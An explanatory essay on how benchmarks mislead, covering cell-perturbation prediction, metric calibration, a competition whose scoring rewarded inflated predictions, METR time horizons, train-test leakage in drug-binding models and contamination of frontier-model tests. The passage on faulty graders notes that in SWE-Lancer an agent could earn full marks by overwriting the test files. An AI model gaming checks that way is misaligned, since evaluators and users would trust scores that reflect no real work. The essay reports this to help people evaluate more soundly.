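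In one dataset, Viñas Torné and colleagues traced part of the shared shift to cell division. They found that 46 per cent of altered RPE1 cells were in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25 per cent of control cells. RPE1 cells have a working p53 protein, which can halt division when chromosomes are damaged. The difference was much smaller in K562 cells, which lack working p53. When the researchers removed some altered RPE1 cells so that the proportion in each phase roughly matched the controls, the models' scores fell significantly.

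A model that predicts halted cell division is predicting a real biological effect. But a biologist choosing which of 500 genes to alter needs to know how their effects differ, which the shared shift doesn't show.

With the average altered cell as the reference, every method scored much lower, and scores no longer closely tracked the amount of systematic variation (the average correlation was 0.21). scGPT now scored slightly higher than the training mean and the other models. It also did best on a second new metric, which checks whether a prediction is closer to the measured result for the correct alteration than to the results for other alterations, though its average lead over the training mean was small. It was particularly accurate for genes involved in basic processes such as making proteins. scGPT's predictions also showed an ability that the usual metric had hidden. When used to identify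 which alterations make chromosomes unstable, they scored 0.73, where guessing scores 0.5, and no other method did substantially better than guessing.

Viñas Torné and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on the chosen reference and work poorly for weak alterations. They suggest that root mean squared error, the typical distance between prediction and measurement, may be more robust. It doesn't depend on a reference, because subtracting the same control values from the prediction and the measurement leaves the distance between them unchanged.

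### Placing a score between two controls

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) argues that the poor results in earlier retests came largely from the metrics. It proposes testing each metric on two controls before using it to judge a model. The negative control is an uninformative prediction, such as the training mean, and the positive control is a prediction about as good as the data allow. One positive control comes from running the same experiment twice and using the first result to predict the second. If a metric gives the two controls similar scores, it can't reliably rank the models between them.

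The two controls also provide a scale for a model's score, a step known as metric calibration:

calibrated score = (model − negative control) / (positive control − negative control)

A score of 0 means the model is no better than the uninformative guess, and 1 means it is as good as the positive control. The formula also works for error metrics, where lower is better, because both differences then change sign.

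Mean squared error shows why the gap between the controls matters. Suppose that an alteration changes 20 of 1,000 genes by one unit each, and that measurement noise alone produces an error of 0.10. Predicting no change gives an error of 0.10 + 20/1,000 = 0.12. A perfect prediction gives 0.10, and a model that predicts every change at half its true size gives 0.105. The calibrated score of that model is

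(0.105 − 0.12) / (0.10 − 0.12) = 0.75.

The model has captured most of what it could, yet its raw error is close to that of the "no change" prediction. Calibration makes the result easier to read but no more precise. If the error varies by 0.01 from one run to the next, the calibrated score varies by 0.5. It is better to use a metric that separates the controls more widely. A metric that counted only the 20 genes that changed would give errors of 1.10 for "no change" and 0.10 for a perfect prediction.

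Miller and colleagues tested 13 metrics on 14 datasets. Mean squared error and correlation measured relative to control cells often failed to separate the controls well. Metrics that gave more weight to certain genes, or that ranked predictions, separated the controls consistently. On the metrics that separated the controls well, deep-learning models beat the training mean, the "no change" prediction and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline for pairs of genes.

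This is compatible with the advice in *Systema* to use root mean squared error, because the two papers address different faults. Shared shifts don't inflate that error the way they inflate a correlation with control as the reference, but noise from thousands of genes that did not respond can still dominate the error.

Developers may pick whichever metric makes their model win. Testing metrics on controls reduces this risk, because the choice of metric then doesn't depend on how any new model scores. A metric computed only on genes that truly changed can't penalise a model for predicting hundreds of changes that never happened. Even on a good metric, beating an uninformative baseline is a modest achievement.

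### Evidence that some foundation models help

The largest reply to the sceptics comes from GenBio AI, a company that builds biological foundation models. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of more than 600 models, including variants of the company's own AIDO family.

Their main dataset, Essential, contains about 2,000 gene alterations in each of four cell lines. They took an embedding of each altered gene from a foundation model and found the training genes with the most similar embeddings. They then based the prediction on the measured effects of altering those genes. Because they used the same simple procedure for every embedding, differences in the scores reflect how useful the embeddings were.

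In the K562 cell line, the best embedding had a calibrated score of 0.77, meaning it closed 77 per cent of the gap between the training mean (the negative control) and the estimated experimental error (the positive control). Combining several foundation models gave the best results overall.

The ten best single embeddings all came from prior knowledge, such as networks of known protein interactions, records of gene functions, and written descriptions of genes that a language model turned into numbers. Models trained on the activity of single cells did less well. Some, including scGPT and GenBio's AIDO.Cell, still clearly beat a principal component analysis baseline, but Geneformer ranked below the training mean. GenBio's own DNA model also ranked below the training mean, which makes it harder to dismiss the study as advertising.

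Cole and colleagues also reproduced the sceptics' result. On the Norman data, foundation models showed no clear advantage, and the differences between embeddings became reliable only on larger datasets. More complex methods for making predictions from embeddings, including GEARS and several generative models, did not beat the nearest-neighbour procedure with the best embedding. Fine-tuning one version of AIDO.Cell helped or hurt depending on the method. The researchers attribute such failures to small perturbation datasets, on which a large model can easily fit noise.

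Part of the remaining dispute is about what counts as a foundation model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues tested models pretrained on cells, but the strongest embeddings here draw on decades of curated biological knowledge. Csendes and colleagues had already found that a random forest with such knowledge beat scGPT and scFoundation. Cole and colleagues' results support the claim that rich information about genes improves predictions, but they give weaker support to the original hope that a model would learn how cells respond by training on millions of unaltered ones. The baselines also differ. Cole and colleagues computed theirs from control cells, whereas Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model drew its description of genes from altered cells, which may make it harder to beat.

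For drugs, the answer depends on how researchers pose the task. On Tahoe-100M, a large dataset of drug responses, no embedding convincingly beat the negative controls at predicting the size of each gene's change, but some did at identifying which genes changed. In another comparison, a small neural network using embeddings matched or beat State, a model from the Arc Institute, on three of six combinations of dataset and metric. But replacing the embeddings with arbitrary labels for the alterations barely changed most of the network's scores, so the foundation models' embeddings were probably not the reason for its success.

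CellGemma, a newer language model, builds the correction for systematic variation into its training by learning how each response deviates from the average one (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*). Its developers, mainly from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, compared it with eight methods in 32 settings, such as those with new drugs or new cell types. CellGemma recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal, against 33 per cent for the average response and 31 per cent for the best earlier model of similarly broad scope.

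That 49 per cent can't be compared directly with the 77 per cent from GenBio, because the two scales start from different points. If the average response were set to zero, CellGemma would score roughly (49 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 24 per cent. The tasks also differ, and many of CellGemma's were harder. Wang and colleagues then used the model to search for drugs that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can target. In laboratory tests, some of the suggested compounds did this and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, though the effect varied between cell lines. Those experiments are evidence that the model is useful, and they don't depend on the choice of benchmark metric.

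### The Virtual Cell Challenge

A metric that works well on existing models can fail once people compete to maximise it. In 2025, the Arc Institute held a public competition in perturbation prediction, the Virtual Cell Challenge, with a first prize of $100,000. More than 1,200 teams submitted results. The institute had altered 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells and withheld some of the measurements for testing. Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three metrics:

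- The perturbation discrimination score measured whether a prediction was closer to the correct measured result than to the results of other alterations.
- The differential expression score measured whether a model picked out the genes whose activity had changed.
- Mean absolute error measured the average distance between predicted and measured activity across all genes.

Almost every model did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, but the rules did not penalize teams for scoring below the mean prediction. A team already below that level could let its error grow without losing anything, and the leading teams concentrated on the other two metrics.

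This mattered because larger predictions could raise the discrimination score. The organisers measured distance by adding up the absolute differences across genes. Suppose that alteration A changes two genes by 3 and 3, while B changes them by 0.2 and −0.2. A model predicts changes of only 0.5 and 0.5 for A. The distance to A is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, and the distance to B is 0.3 + 0.7 = 1, so the metric counts the prediction as closer to the wrong alteration. Multiplying the prediction by 100 gives 50 and 50, which is 94 away from A and 100 away from B. The metric now counts it as a correct match, even though the predicted changes are far too large.

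The general reason follows from the arithmetic. If p is the predicted change in a gene, t is the true change, and the multiplier c is large enough, then

|cp − t| = c|p| − t × (sign of p).

The first term is the same for every alteration under comparison, so the ranking depends only on the second, which rewards correct signs on the genes that change most. Inflating the numbers removes the penalty for getting their sizes wrong.

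The third-placed team, which had published an analysis of the effect, scaled its predictions in this way and chose the multiplier by testing on the training data. The runner-up based its approach on the observation that the discrimination score carried about twice the weight of the differential expression score. The winning team, from BioMap Research, trained its model directly on a combination of the three metrics. It also gave the model basic statistics, such as how often each gene had changed in the training data, after finding that purely AI-based approaches did not consistently beat statistical baselines.

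The Arc Institute does not quite consider the scaling effect a bug, and says teams still needed real biological signal to do well on the differential expression score. During the competition, however, it added a Generalist Prize, also worth $100,000, for the team with the best average rank across seven metrics. The prize went to Altos Labs, which had not finished in the top three on the original scoring. *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, a post by one of the competing teams, criticizes the lack of biologically meaningful and robust metrics.

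For the second competition, the organisers changed the task and the scoring. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams had to predict the effects of reducing gene activity in cell lines for which they had data only from unaltered cells. The public leaderboard used three cell lines, and the organisers chose the winners using three others. The final ranking combined six metrics because a narrow scoring function "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology".

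Illumina (2026), which makes DNA-sequencing machines, announced in November that its team had won. The team scored 0.4399, according to DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the results. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second with 0.3348, and the drug company Xaira Therapeutics came third with 0.3263.

The top five teams all started from real experiments in other cells and adjusted the results to the new cells. They could do this because 298 of the 300 altered genes appeared in existing data from two other cell lines. Illumina had a large private collection of such experiments, while FlowState spent much of its effort making 222 datasets from 128 public studies comparable. Xaira was the only team in the top three to build its entry around a large foundation model, and it combined that model's output with earlier experiments and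 a statistical correction.

According to DeepTech, the Arc Institute's analysis of the ten leading models on the validation data found that their predictions varied too little between cell lines. When the same gene is altered in different cell lines, the measured responses have an average similarity of 0.55, but the models' predictions had a similarity of between 0.77 and 0.89. The models had learned what cell lines have in common but largely missed their differences, much as earlier models had learned the shift common to all alterations. David Burke, an adviser to the institute, said that the models did not yet offer much beyond a measurement from another cell line. For this task, copying that measurement is a more demanding negative control than using an average.

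The models also predicted too many changes. In the validation data, an alteration typically had a significant effect on 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted a median of about 500. A model can take first place despite that many false alarms, but a biologist could not treat its output as a list of affected genes.

Small differences in rank meant little, because changing only how a team turned its average predictions into simulated single cells could move the score by 0.004, about twice the gap between third and fourth place. Illumina's lead of 0.105 was far too large to explain this way.

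### Wrong answers and faulty graders

The highest achievable score on benchmarks for frontier models is also often below 100 per cent. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the official answer to 60 of them is wrong. A model that answers everything correctly scores 94 per cent. If one model scores 90 per cent and another 93, and both are marked wrong on all 60 faulty questions, the first has made 40 real mistakes and the second 10, a fourfold difference that appears as only three percentage points in their scores.

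A score of 97 per cent on the same test would be suspicious. The model would have had to reproduce at least 30 of the wrong answers in the answer key, perhaps because it shared the question writers' misconceptions or because the answers were in its training data.

Broken tasks lower the maximum possible score further. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in one part of OSWorld, so a flawless agent could have completed only 33, or 72 per cent. An agent that scored 50 per cent would have completed about 70 per cent of the working tasks. Evaluators who don't know about the broken tasks will underestimate the agent.

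Faulty grading can also raise the score an agent can get without solving any tasks. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent that did nothing scored 38 per cent, so the GPT-4o agent's 35 per cent would become a calibrated score of about −0.05. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could earn full marks by overwriting the test files, so no rescaling could distinguish it from an agent that solved every task.

Evaluators can look for these faults before testing any model. They can give the grading program an empty answer, which should fail, and a known correct solution, which should pass. They should also try correct solutions that differ from the official one, because a grader may wrongly reject them. These checks serve as negative and positive controls do in biology, although an empty answer will not reveal every way to cheat.

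### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's time horizon avoids a fixed maximum by expressing ability in human working time. The calculation assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer for people:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success, so a four-hour horizon does not mean that the model can reliably complete four-hour tasks. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks.

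There is no upper limit to h, but evaluators can only estimate it well if they have enough tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) wrote in a progress report that most of its original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, so it needed longer ones. The shortage of long tasks made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gave the model's horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She noted that the set of tasks was nearly exhausted and that the human times for long tasks were more often guessed than measured. Measuring those times by having two people attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work.

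The human times also affect the horizon directly. METR had averaged the times of people who succeeded at a task and treated the result as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a forum author writing as ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty included. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate. The trend could still be wrong if METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the author could not check without more data.

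The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside that range the usual assumption held up fairly well, so the finding casts more doubt on the early part of METR's trend than on the recent part.

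METR published its latest assessment in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that skills relevant to AI research are advancing fast but becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Longer tasks help with saturation, but much of the work in AI research has no answer that a program can check.

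METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers rated none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a weakness that the time horizon on checkable tasks would not reveal. The first task also has the opposite problem to a saturated test, because every design failed and the result can't distinguish a model that came close from one that was hopeless.

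Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections of METR's horizon with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on the use of AI inside their companies. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap suggests that a horizon measured on self-contained tasks with checkable answers is a poor estimate of how long a model can work unaided in a company, where instructions are often incomplete and success is harder to define. It does not show that METR's own measurements were wrong by that much, because Naam derived the projections from a different index of AI capability.

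## Overlap between training data and test data

Overlap between the training data and the test data can make a score misleading even when the comparison is fair and the metric is sound. The training data may contain an exact copy of a test case, including the answer, or a near-duplicate, such as the same protein bound to a slightly altered drug. It may also contain no close match but hundreds of cases of the same general type, so that the model does well on that type and badly on others.

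Developers can easily remove exact copies, but near-duplicates are harder because someone has to decide how similar is too similar. A model meant for familiar proteins should be tested on familiar proteins, so heavy exposure to related cases isn't always a fault. It becomes a problem when developers present the score as evidence of how the model performs on unfamiliar ones.

All of these problems have affected models that predict how drugs bind proteins. Most drugs are small molecules that bind in a pocket on a protein's surface, and chemists call a molecule bound this way a ligand. Some models predict the ligand's affinity (how tightly it binds), and others predict its pose (its position and orientation in the pocket). Both kinds learn largely from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of experimental structures, but drug developers often need predictions for proteins that hardly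 appear there.

### Near-duplicates in a standard test

Researchers have typically trained affinity models on PDBbind, a collection of 19,443 protein-ligand complexes with measured affinities, and tested them on the CASF benchmark, whose 2016 version contains 285 complexes. Keeping those 285 out of the training data removes the exact copies. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, looked for the near-duplicates that remained.

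Their filter removes a training complex if it meets three conditions with respect to any test complex:

- The proteins have similar shapes, with a TM score above 0.8. This score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical.
- The ligands are alike in chemistry and position: T + (1 − d) > 0.8. Here T is chemical similarity from 0 to 1, and d is the typical distance between the two ligands' atoms, in ångströms, once the proteins are lined up. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom.
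- The affinities differ by no more than one unit on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of ten.

If two ligands have a chemical similarity of 0.6 and are 0.5 ångströms apart, the sum is 0.6 + (1 − 0.5) = 1.1 and the filter removes the training complex. If they are 1.5 ångströms apart, the sum is 0.6 + (1 − 1.5) = 0.1 and the complex stays. The condition on affinity keeps similar complexes with very different affinities, because a model that copied the affinity from training would get those test complexes wrong. Another rule removes training complexes with almost the same ligand as a test complex and a similar affinity, even if the proteins differ.

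Comparing shapes catches pairs of similar proteins that comparing amino-acid sequences could miss. One pair shared only 53 per cent of their sequence but had identical binding pockets.

Graber and colleagues found nearly 600 close matches between the training and test data, involving 49 per cent of the test complexes. To show how much a model could gain from these matches, they wrote a program that predicts a test complex's affinity by averaging the affinities of the five most similar training complexes. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, competitive with some published deep-learning models. When the program matched complexes by ligand alone, the correlation was still 0.707.

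The researchers had to remove only 4 per cent of the training complexes to eliminate the overlap. They removed another 7.8 per cent to thin out clusters of near-identical complexes within the training data, and named the result PDBbind CleanSplit. With this training set, the lookup program's correlation fell to 0.653, which is still far above zero, so the cleaned data retain some useful resemblance to the test data.

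Graber and colleagues could not retrain most of the leading models because code or instructions were missing or data was private, but they succeeded with two. After retraining on the cleaned data, Pafnucy, a model from 2018, had a correlation of 0.746, and its typical error rose from 1.046 to 1.484 log units, which means its predictions were typically off by a factor of about 30 instead of 11. GenScore, a newer model, declined much less, to a correlation of 0.780. Leakage had therefore inflated the two models' scores by very different amounts, so subtracting a fixed penalty from every published result would not have corrected for it.

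The researchers' own model, GEMS, did best on the cleaned data, with a correlation of 0.803. But its performance also dropped at first and recovered only after they redesigned it and added embeddings from protein and chemical language models. They made no such changes to Pafnucy or GenScore. If the CASF scores guided the changes to GEMS, it was also partly fitted to the test.

A comparison within the benchmark gives better evidence that cleaning helped. Of the 285 test complexes, 144 had no close match even in the original training data. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 when trained on all the data and 1.367 when trained on CleanSplit, which has fewer examples. Similarly, the four methods that Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) retrained on an earlier cleaned version of the data in *Leak Proof PDBBind* consistently did better on complexes published since 2020.

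Graber and colleagues also removed the protein from GEMS's input. Trained on the original data, GEMS still had an error of only 1.424 and beat several published models, although no method can work out how a drug fits a protein without information about that protein. When GEMS was trained on CleanSplit instead, its error without the protein rose to 1.572.

### New structures that resemble old ones

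Many developers try to prevent leakage by testing only on data published after training ended. This rules out exact copies but not near-duplicates, because scientists keep studying the same proteins. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2026), in *Addendum*, measured how much information leaks under different ways of splitting data, on a scale where lower is better. For PLINDER, a large collection of protein–ligand structures, a split by date scored 0.368, compared with 0.068 for a split that grouped similar complexes together.

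The same weakness affects tests of co-folding models such as AlphaFold3, which predict the protein's shape and the ligand's pose together. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark named Runs N' Poses from 2,600 high-quality structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. They measured how closely each structure resembled the training data by multiplying how much of its pocket matches a pocket in a training structure by how far its ligand overlaps the training ligand in volume and chemical features. A high value requires a similar ligand in a similar pose in a similar pocket.

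About 75 per cent of the ligands in these new structures scored above 50 out of 100. In PoseBusters, an older and widely used benchmark, 87 per cent of the complexes did, which helps explain why co-folding models perform well on it.

Škrinjar and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the ligand was within 2 ångströms of its true position and its contacts with the protein were accurate. All four models became less accurate as similarity to the training data fell. They usually found the right pocket and modelled it well but misplaced the ligand.

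Unfamiliar cases might be harder, so the researchers also ran a conventional docking program, which uses approximate physics to fit a ligand into a given protein shape. Given the true shape, the program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar cases, so the unfamiliar ligands were not unusually hard to place once the protein's shape was known. But the true shape gave the program a large advantage, because nobody knows it exactly before the experiment.

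Another baseline copied the ligand's pose from the most similar training structure and adjusted it slightly. On familiar cases it came quite close to AlphaFold3, especially when only the ligand's position counted. This baseline is not a practical tool, because finding the most similar structure requires knowing the true pose, but it shows that a method could succeed on much of the benchmark by copying.

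Training on more data of the same kind did not discernibly improve Boltz-2's performance on test cases unlike its training data. Its training set included structures up to June 2023, which added more than 25,000 PDB entries and made more of the test cases familiar.

More recent models still do poorly on the least familiar group, where similarity is below 20. *Co-Folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) tested four models on 90 ligands from this group and 526 from FoldBench, a broader benchmark.

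| Model | Success on FoldBench | Success on least familiar group |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 62.7% | 21.1% |
| OpenDDE | 55.3% | 15.6% |

AlphaFold3 and ESMFold2 differ by one ligand out of 90. Jang and colleagues' method, which combines the internal representations of all four models, improved the weaker models but did not exceed AlphaFold3's success rate.

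Isomorphic Labs (2026), the drug-discovery company that developed AlphaFold3 with Google DeepMind, reports that its newer system, IsoDDE, raises accuracy on this group from AlphaFold3's 23.3 per cent to 50 per cent. If outsiders confirm these figures, the weakness lies in particular models rather than the whole approach, although IsoDDE would still get half of its predictions wrong.

A chemist with a new target can't calculate the Runs N' Poses similarity in advance, because it depends on the unknown pose. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement among a model's predictions is a more practical warning sign. For each of seven models, they compared its 25 predictions for the same complex with one another. The predictions differed by 0.30 ångströms on average when all 25 were correct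 and by 3.11 ångströms when all were wrong. A score based on this agreement separated correct from incorrect answers with an accuracy of 0.866, where guessing scores 0.5. The models' own confidence in the contact between protein and ligand scored 0.757. Agreement also predicted success better than similarity to the training data did. However, agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is correct, since a model can give the same wrong answer 25 times.

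### Familiar protein families

A model may have no near-duplicate of a test case and still benefit from long experience with its family, a group of proteins with related sequences. Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE*, measured this benefit for affinity models. They grouped the proteins in PDBbind by sequence and counted the structures in each family. They then defined a gap:

G = r(301 or more structures) − r(1 structure)

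Here r is the correlation between predicted and measured affinity. If a family has only one structure, that structure is the test case, so the collection has no relatives for a model to learn from. Large families have more varied affinities, which tends to raise r, so the researchers compared only complexes within a fixed range of affinity.

Researchers compared Nesso-1, a recent co-folding model that predicts binding affinity, with a random forest that used the ligand's chemical features and the protein's amino-acid composition. They excluded the protein family used for testing from the forest's training data.

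| Structures in family | 1 | 2–5 | 6–20 | 21–80 | 81–300 | 301+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesso-1 | 0.105 | 0.225 | 0.378 | 0.421 | 0.437 | 0.551 |
| Random forest | 0.259 | 0.264 | 0.257 | 0.254 | 0.196 | 0.177 |

Nesso-1's gap is 0.551 − 0.105 = +0.446, and the forest's is −0.082. If large families were easier to predict, the forest should have done better on them too.

An overall score hides this pattern. Across all complexes and the full range of affinities, Nesso-1 had a correlation of 0.588 and the forest 0.479. In families with five structures or fewer, the forest had the higher correlation, at 0.411 against 0.324 for Nesso-1. That lead is modest, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.007 to 0.167, but the forest is a far simpler method and was at least as good in the families that most resemble a new drug target.

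Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also checked whether repeated proteins explained the gap. In the largest families, 74 per cent of the complexes contained a protein whose exact sequence appeared elsewhere in the collection. When they excluded all of these repeats, Nesso-1's gap was +0.49, so familiarity with the family mattered even without another copy of the same protein.

Some protein families tend to bind their ligands more tightly than others, so a protein's family helps predict affinity. On a random split of the data, a predictor that gave every complex its family's average affinity had a correlation of 0.564, close to Nesso-1's overall score. This predictor cannot distinguish a good drug from a bad one for the same protein. A correlation near 0.6 on a random split is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what determines binding.

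A separate experiment on poses suggests that some of the weakness comes from missing input. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues tested Boltz-2 on 50 unfamiliar proteins, from families with a single structure, and 50 familiar ones, from the largest families. They first withheld the usual evolutionary data, an alignment of related sequences that indicates which parts of a protein change together. Boltz-2 found the correct pose for 2 per cent of the unfamiliar proteins and 66 per cent of the familiar ones. With the alignments, its success rate rose to 46 per cent on the unfamiliar proteins and stayed at 66 per cent on the familiar ones. This result concerns Boltz-2's poses, so it does not show that evolutionary data would close Nesso-1's gap in affinity.

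The researchers avoid the word "leakage" because they don't know what Nesso-1's developers trained it on. A family's size in PDBbind is only a stand-in for exposure during training. Well-studied families may also differ in other ways, such as better measurements or pockets that suit drugs, although the forest's flat results count against a simple version of that explanation. The largest-family group contains only seven families, but leaving out any one of them changed Nesso-1's gap by at most 0.015.

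The evidence on Boltz-2's affinity predictions is weaker. Its gap was larger, at about +0.62, but the team could run it on only 583 complexes, and the result was less certain when every family was weighted equally. All the complexes in the main analysis also date from before 2020. For a newer test, the researchers used 643 compounds measured against one viral protein. Ranking the compounds by molecular weight gave a correlation of 0.469, compared with 0.486 for Nesso-1 and 0.395 for Boltz-2. One protein can't establish a general rule, but a drug developer would want a model to beat molecular weight by a larger margin.

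### Blind tests

The surest way to keep answers out of the training data is to collect predictions before anyone publishes the answers. Protein scientists have done this every two years since 1994 in an experiment called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers obtain the sequences of proteins whose structures other scientists have just solved or are about to solve but have not released. Competitors usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Assessors then compare each prediction with the experimental structure without knowing which team made it, so the experiment is doubly blind (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*).

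CASP's organisers also separate proteins that have relatives of known structure from "free modelling" targets, which have no detectable ones. A model that mainly copied known structures should do much worse on the free modelling targets.

In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 in the fourteenth round, CASP14. The backbones of its predicted structures were typically within about 1.5 ångströms of the experimental ones, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*. *Protein Structure Prediction* gives average TM scores, which measure similarity of shape, for each type of target. AlphaFold2 scored 0.95 on the easiest targets and 0.84 on the 23 free-modelling ones, while the next-best group, from David Baker's laboratory, scored 0.84 and 0.61. AlphaFold2 therefore did as well on proteins without known relatives as its closest rival did on the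 easiest proteins. Lupas and colleagues, who served as assessors, called it "an astonishing breakthrough".

This broad claim about unseen proteins held up in a test whose answers nobody could have trained on. Škrinjar and colleagues point out that AlphaFold2 could draw on evolutionary patterns in billions of protein sequences, even for proteins that resembled no known structure. This may explain why the claim held up, and AlphaFold2 does worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack related sequences. Evolution has left no comparable record of how proteins bind synthetic drugs, which may be why predicting drug binding has proved harder.

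A blind test can still contain cases that closely resemble public data. For a later round of CASP, the organisers obtained unreleased drug complexes from pharmaceutical companies, but the set was small and very similar structures were already public. Škrinjar and colleagues concluded that little could be learned about deep learning specifically from the results. Evaluators who withhold the answers, as the organisers of the Virtual Cell Challenge also did, also need to measure how much the test cases differ from existing data.

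A larger prospective test was more favorable to co-folding models. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared predictions with 489 experimental structures of one enzyme, Mac1, bound to different ligands. AlphaFold3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 put the ligand in the right part of the pocket in 90 to 92 per cent of cases, compared with 80 per cent for a conventional docking program. The study reports that co-folding could accurately predict the poses of ligands unlike those in the training data. However, placing a ligand in the right part of the pocket is a looser standard than predicting its pose correctly, and good results with new ligands on one enzyme don't show how well the models would work on a new protein.

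### Contamination in tests of frontier models

Developers train frontier models on much of the public internet, where benchmark questions and answers also appear. A search for exact matches can find copied questions, the plainest form of contamination, but it will miss near-duplicates such as translations, paraphrases and worked solutions to almost identical problems. Outsiders usually can't search at all, because developers rarely publish their training data.

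SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of AI programming, was especially exposed to overlap with training data because the programmers' original fixes are public. It consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from public software projects. An agent receives the description of one and the project's code, and passes if its changes satisfy a hidden set of tests.

OpenAI released this version of the benchmark in 2024, but announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on it. For some tasks, every leading model OpenAI examined, including competitors' models, could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task description. OpenAI also checked 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

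These faults push scores in opposite directions. The roughly 82 faulty tasks could lower the maximum score for correct work to about 84 per cent, much as broken tasks did in OSWorld. But a model that had memorised the original fix would also supply the unstated details the tests require. Near the top of the scale, a higher score could therefore reflect more memorisation rather than better programming.

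OpenAI's evidence shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many points they gained from this. Measuring that requires a new test of equal difficulty. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, wrote one called GSM1k to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k, which showed that contamination was real. The most capable models of the time showed little or no drop, so contamination did not explain their success.

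That conclusion depended on matching the difficulty of the tasks. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, includes tasks from companies' private code. When it appeared in 2025, the best models solved less than a quarter of its public tasks and less than a fifth of its private ones. The gap may be partly because the models had seen less of the private code in training, but the private tasks may also have been harder.

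Private tests also have drawbacks. Outsiders can't check the questions for errors, and a test stops being private if the developer keeps the questions that evaluators send to its model. Replacing questions regularly limits this exposure, but evaluators have to match the difficulty of each new set to that of the old one.

### Open problems in mathematics

An unsolved mathematical problem protects against overlap better than a private test does, because a model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. The answers to a private test already exist and can leak into training data. If a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, accepts the model's proof, evaluators also don't have to rely on a grader's judgement. The model may still combine known methods from the literature, as human mathematicians do.

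Open problems can test a model's ability to produce new proofs only if they are actually unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. The literature search was useful, but it was not evidence that the model could produce new proofs.

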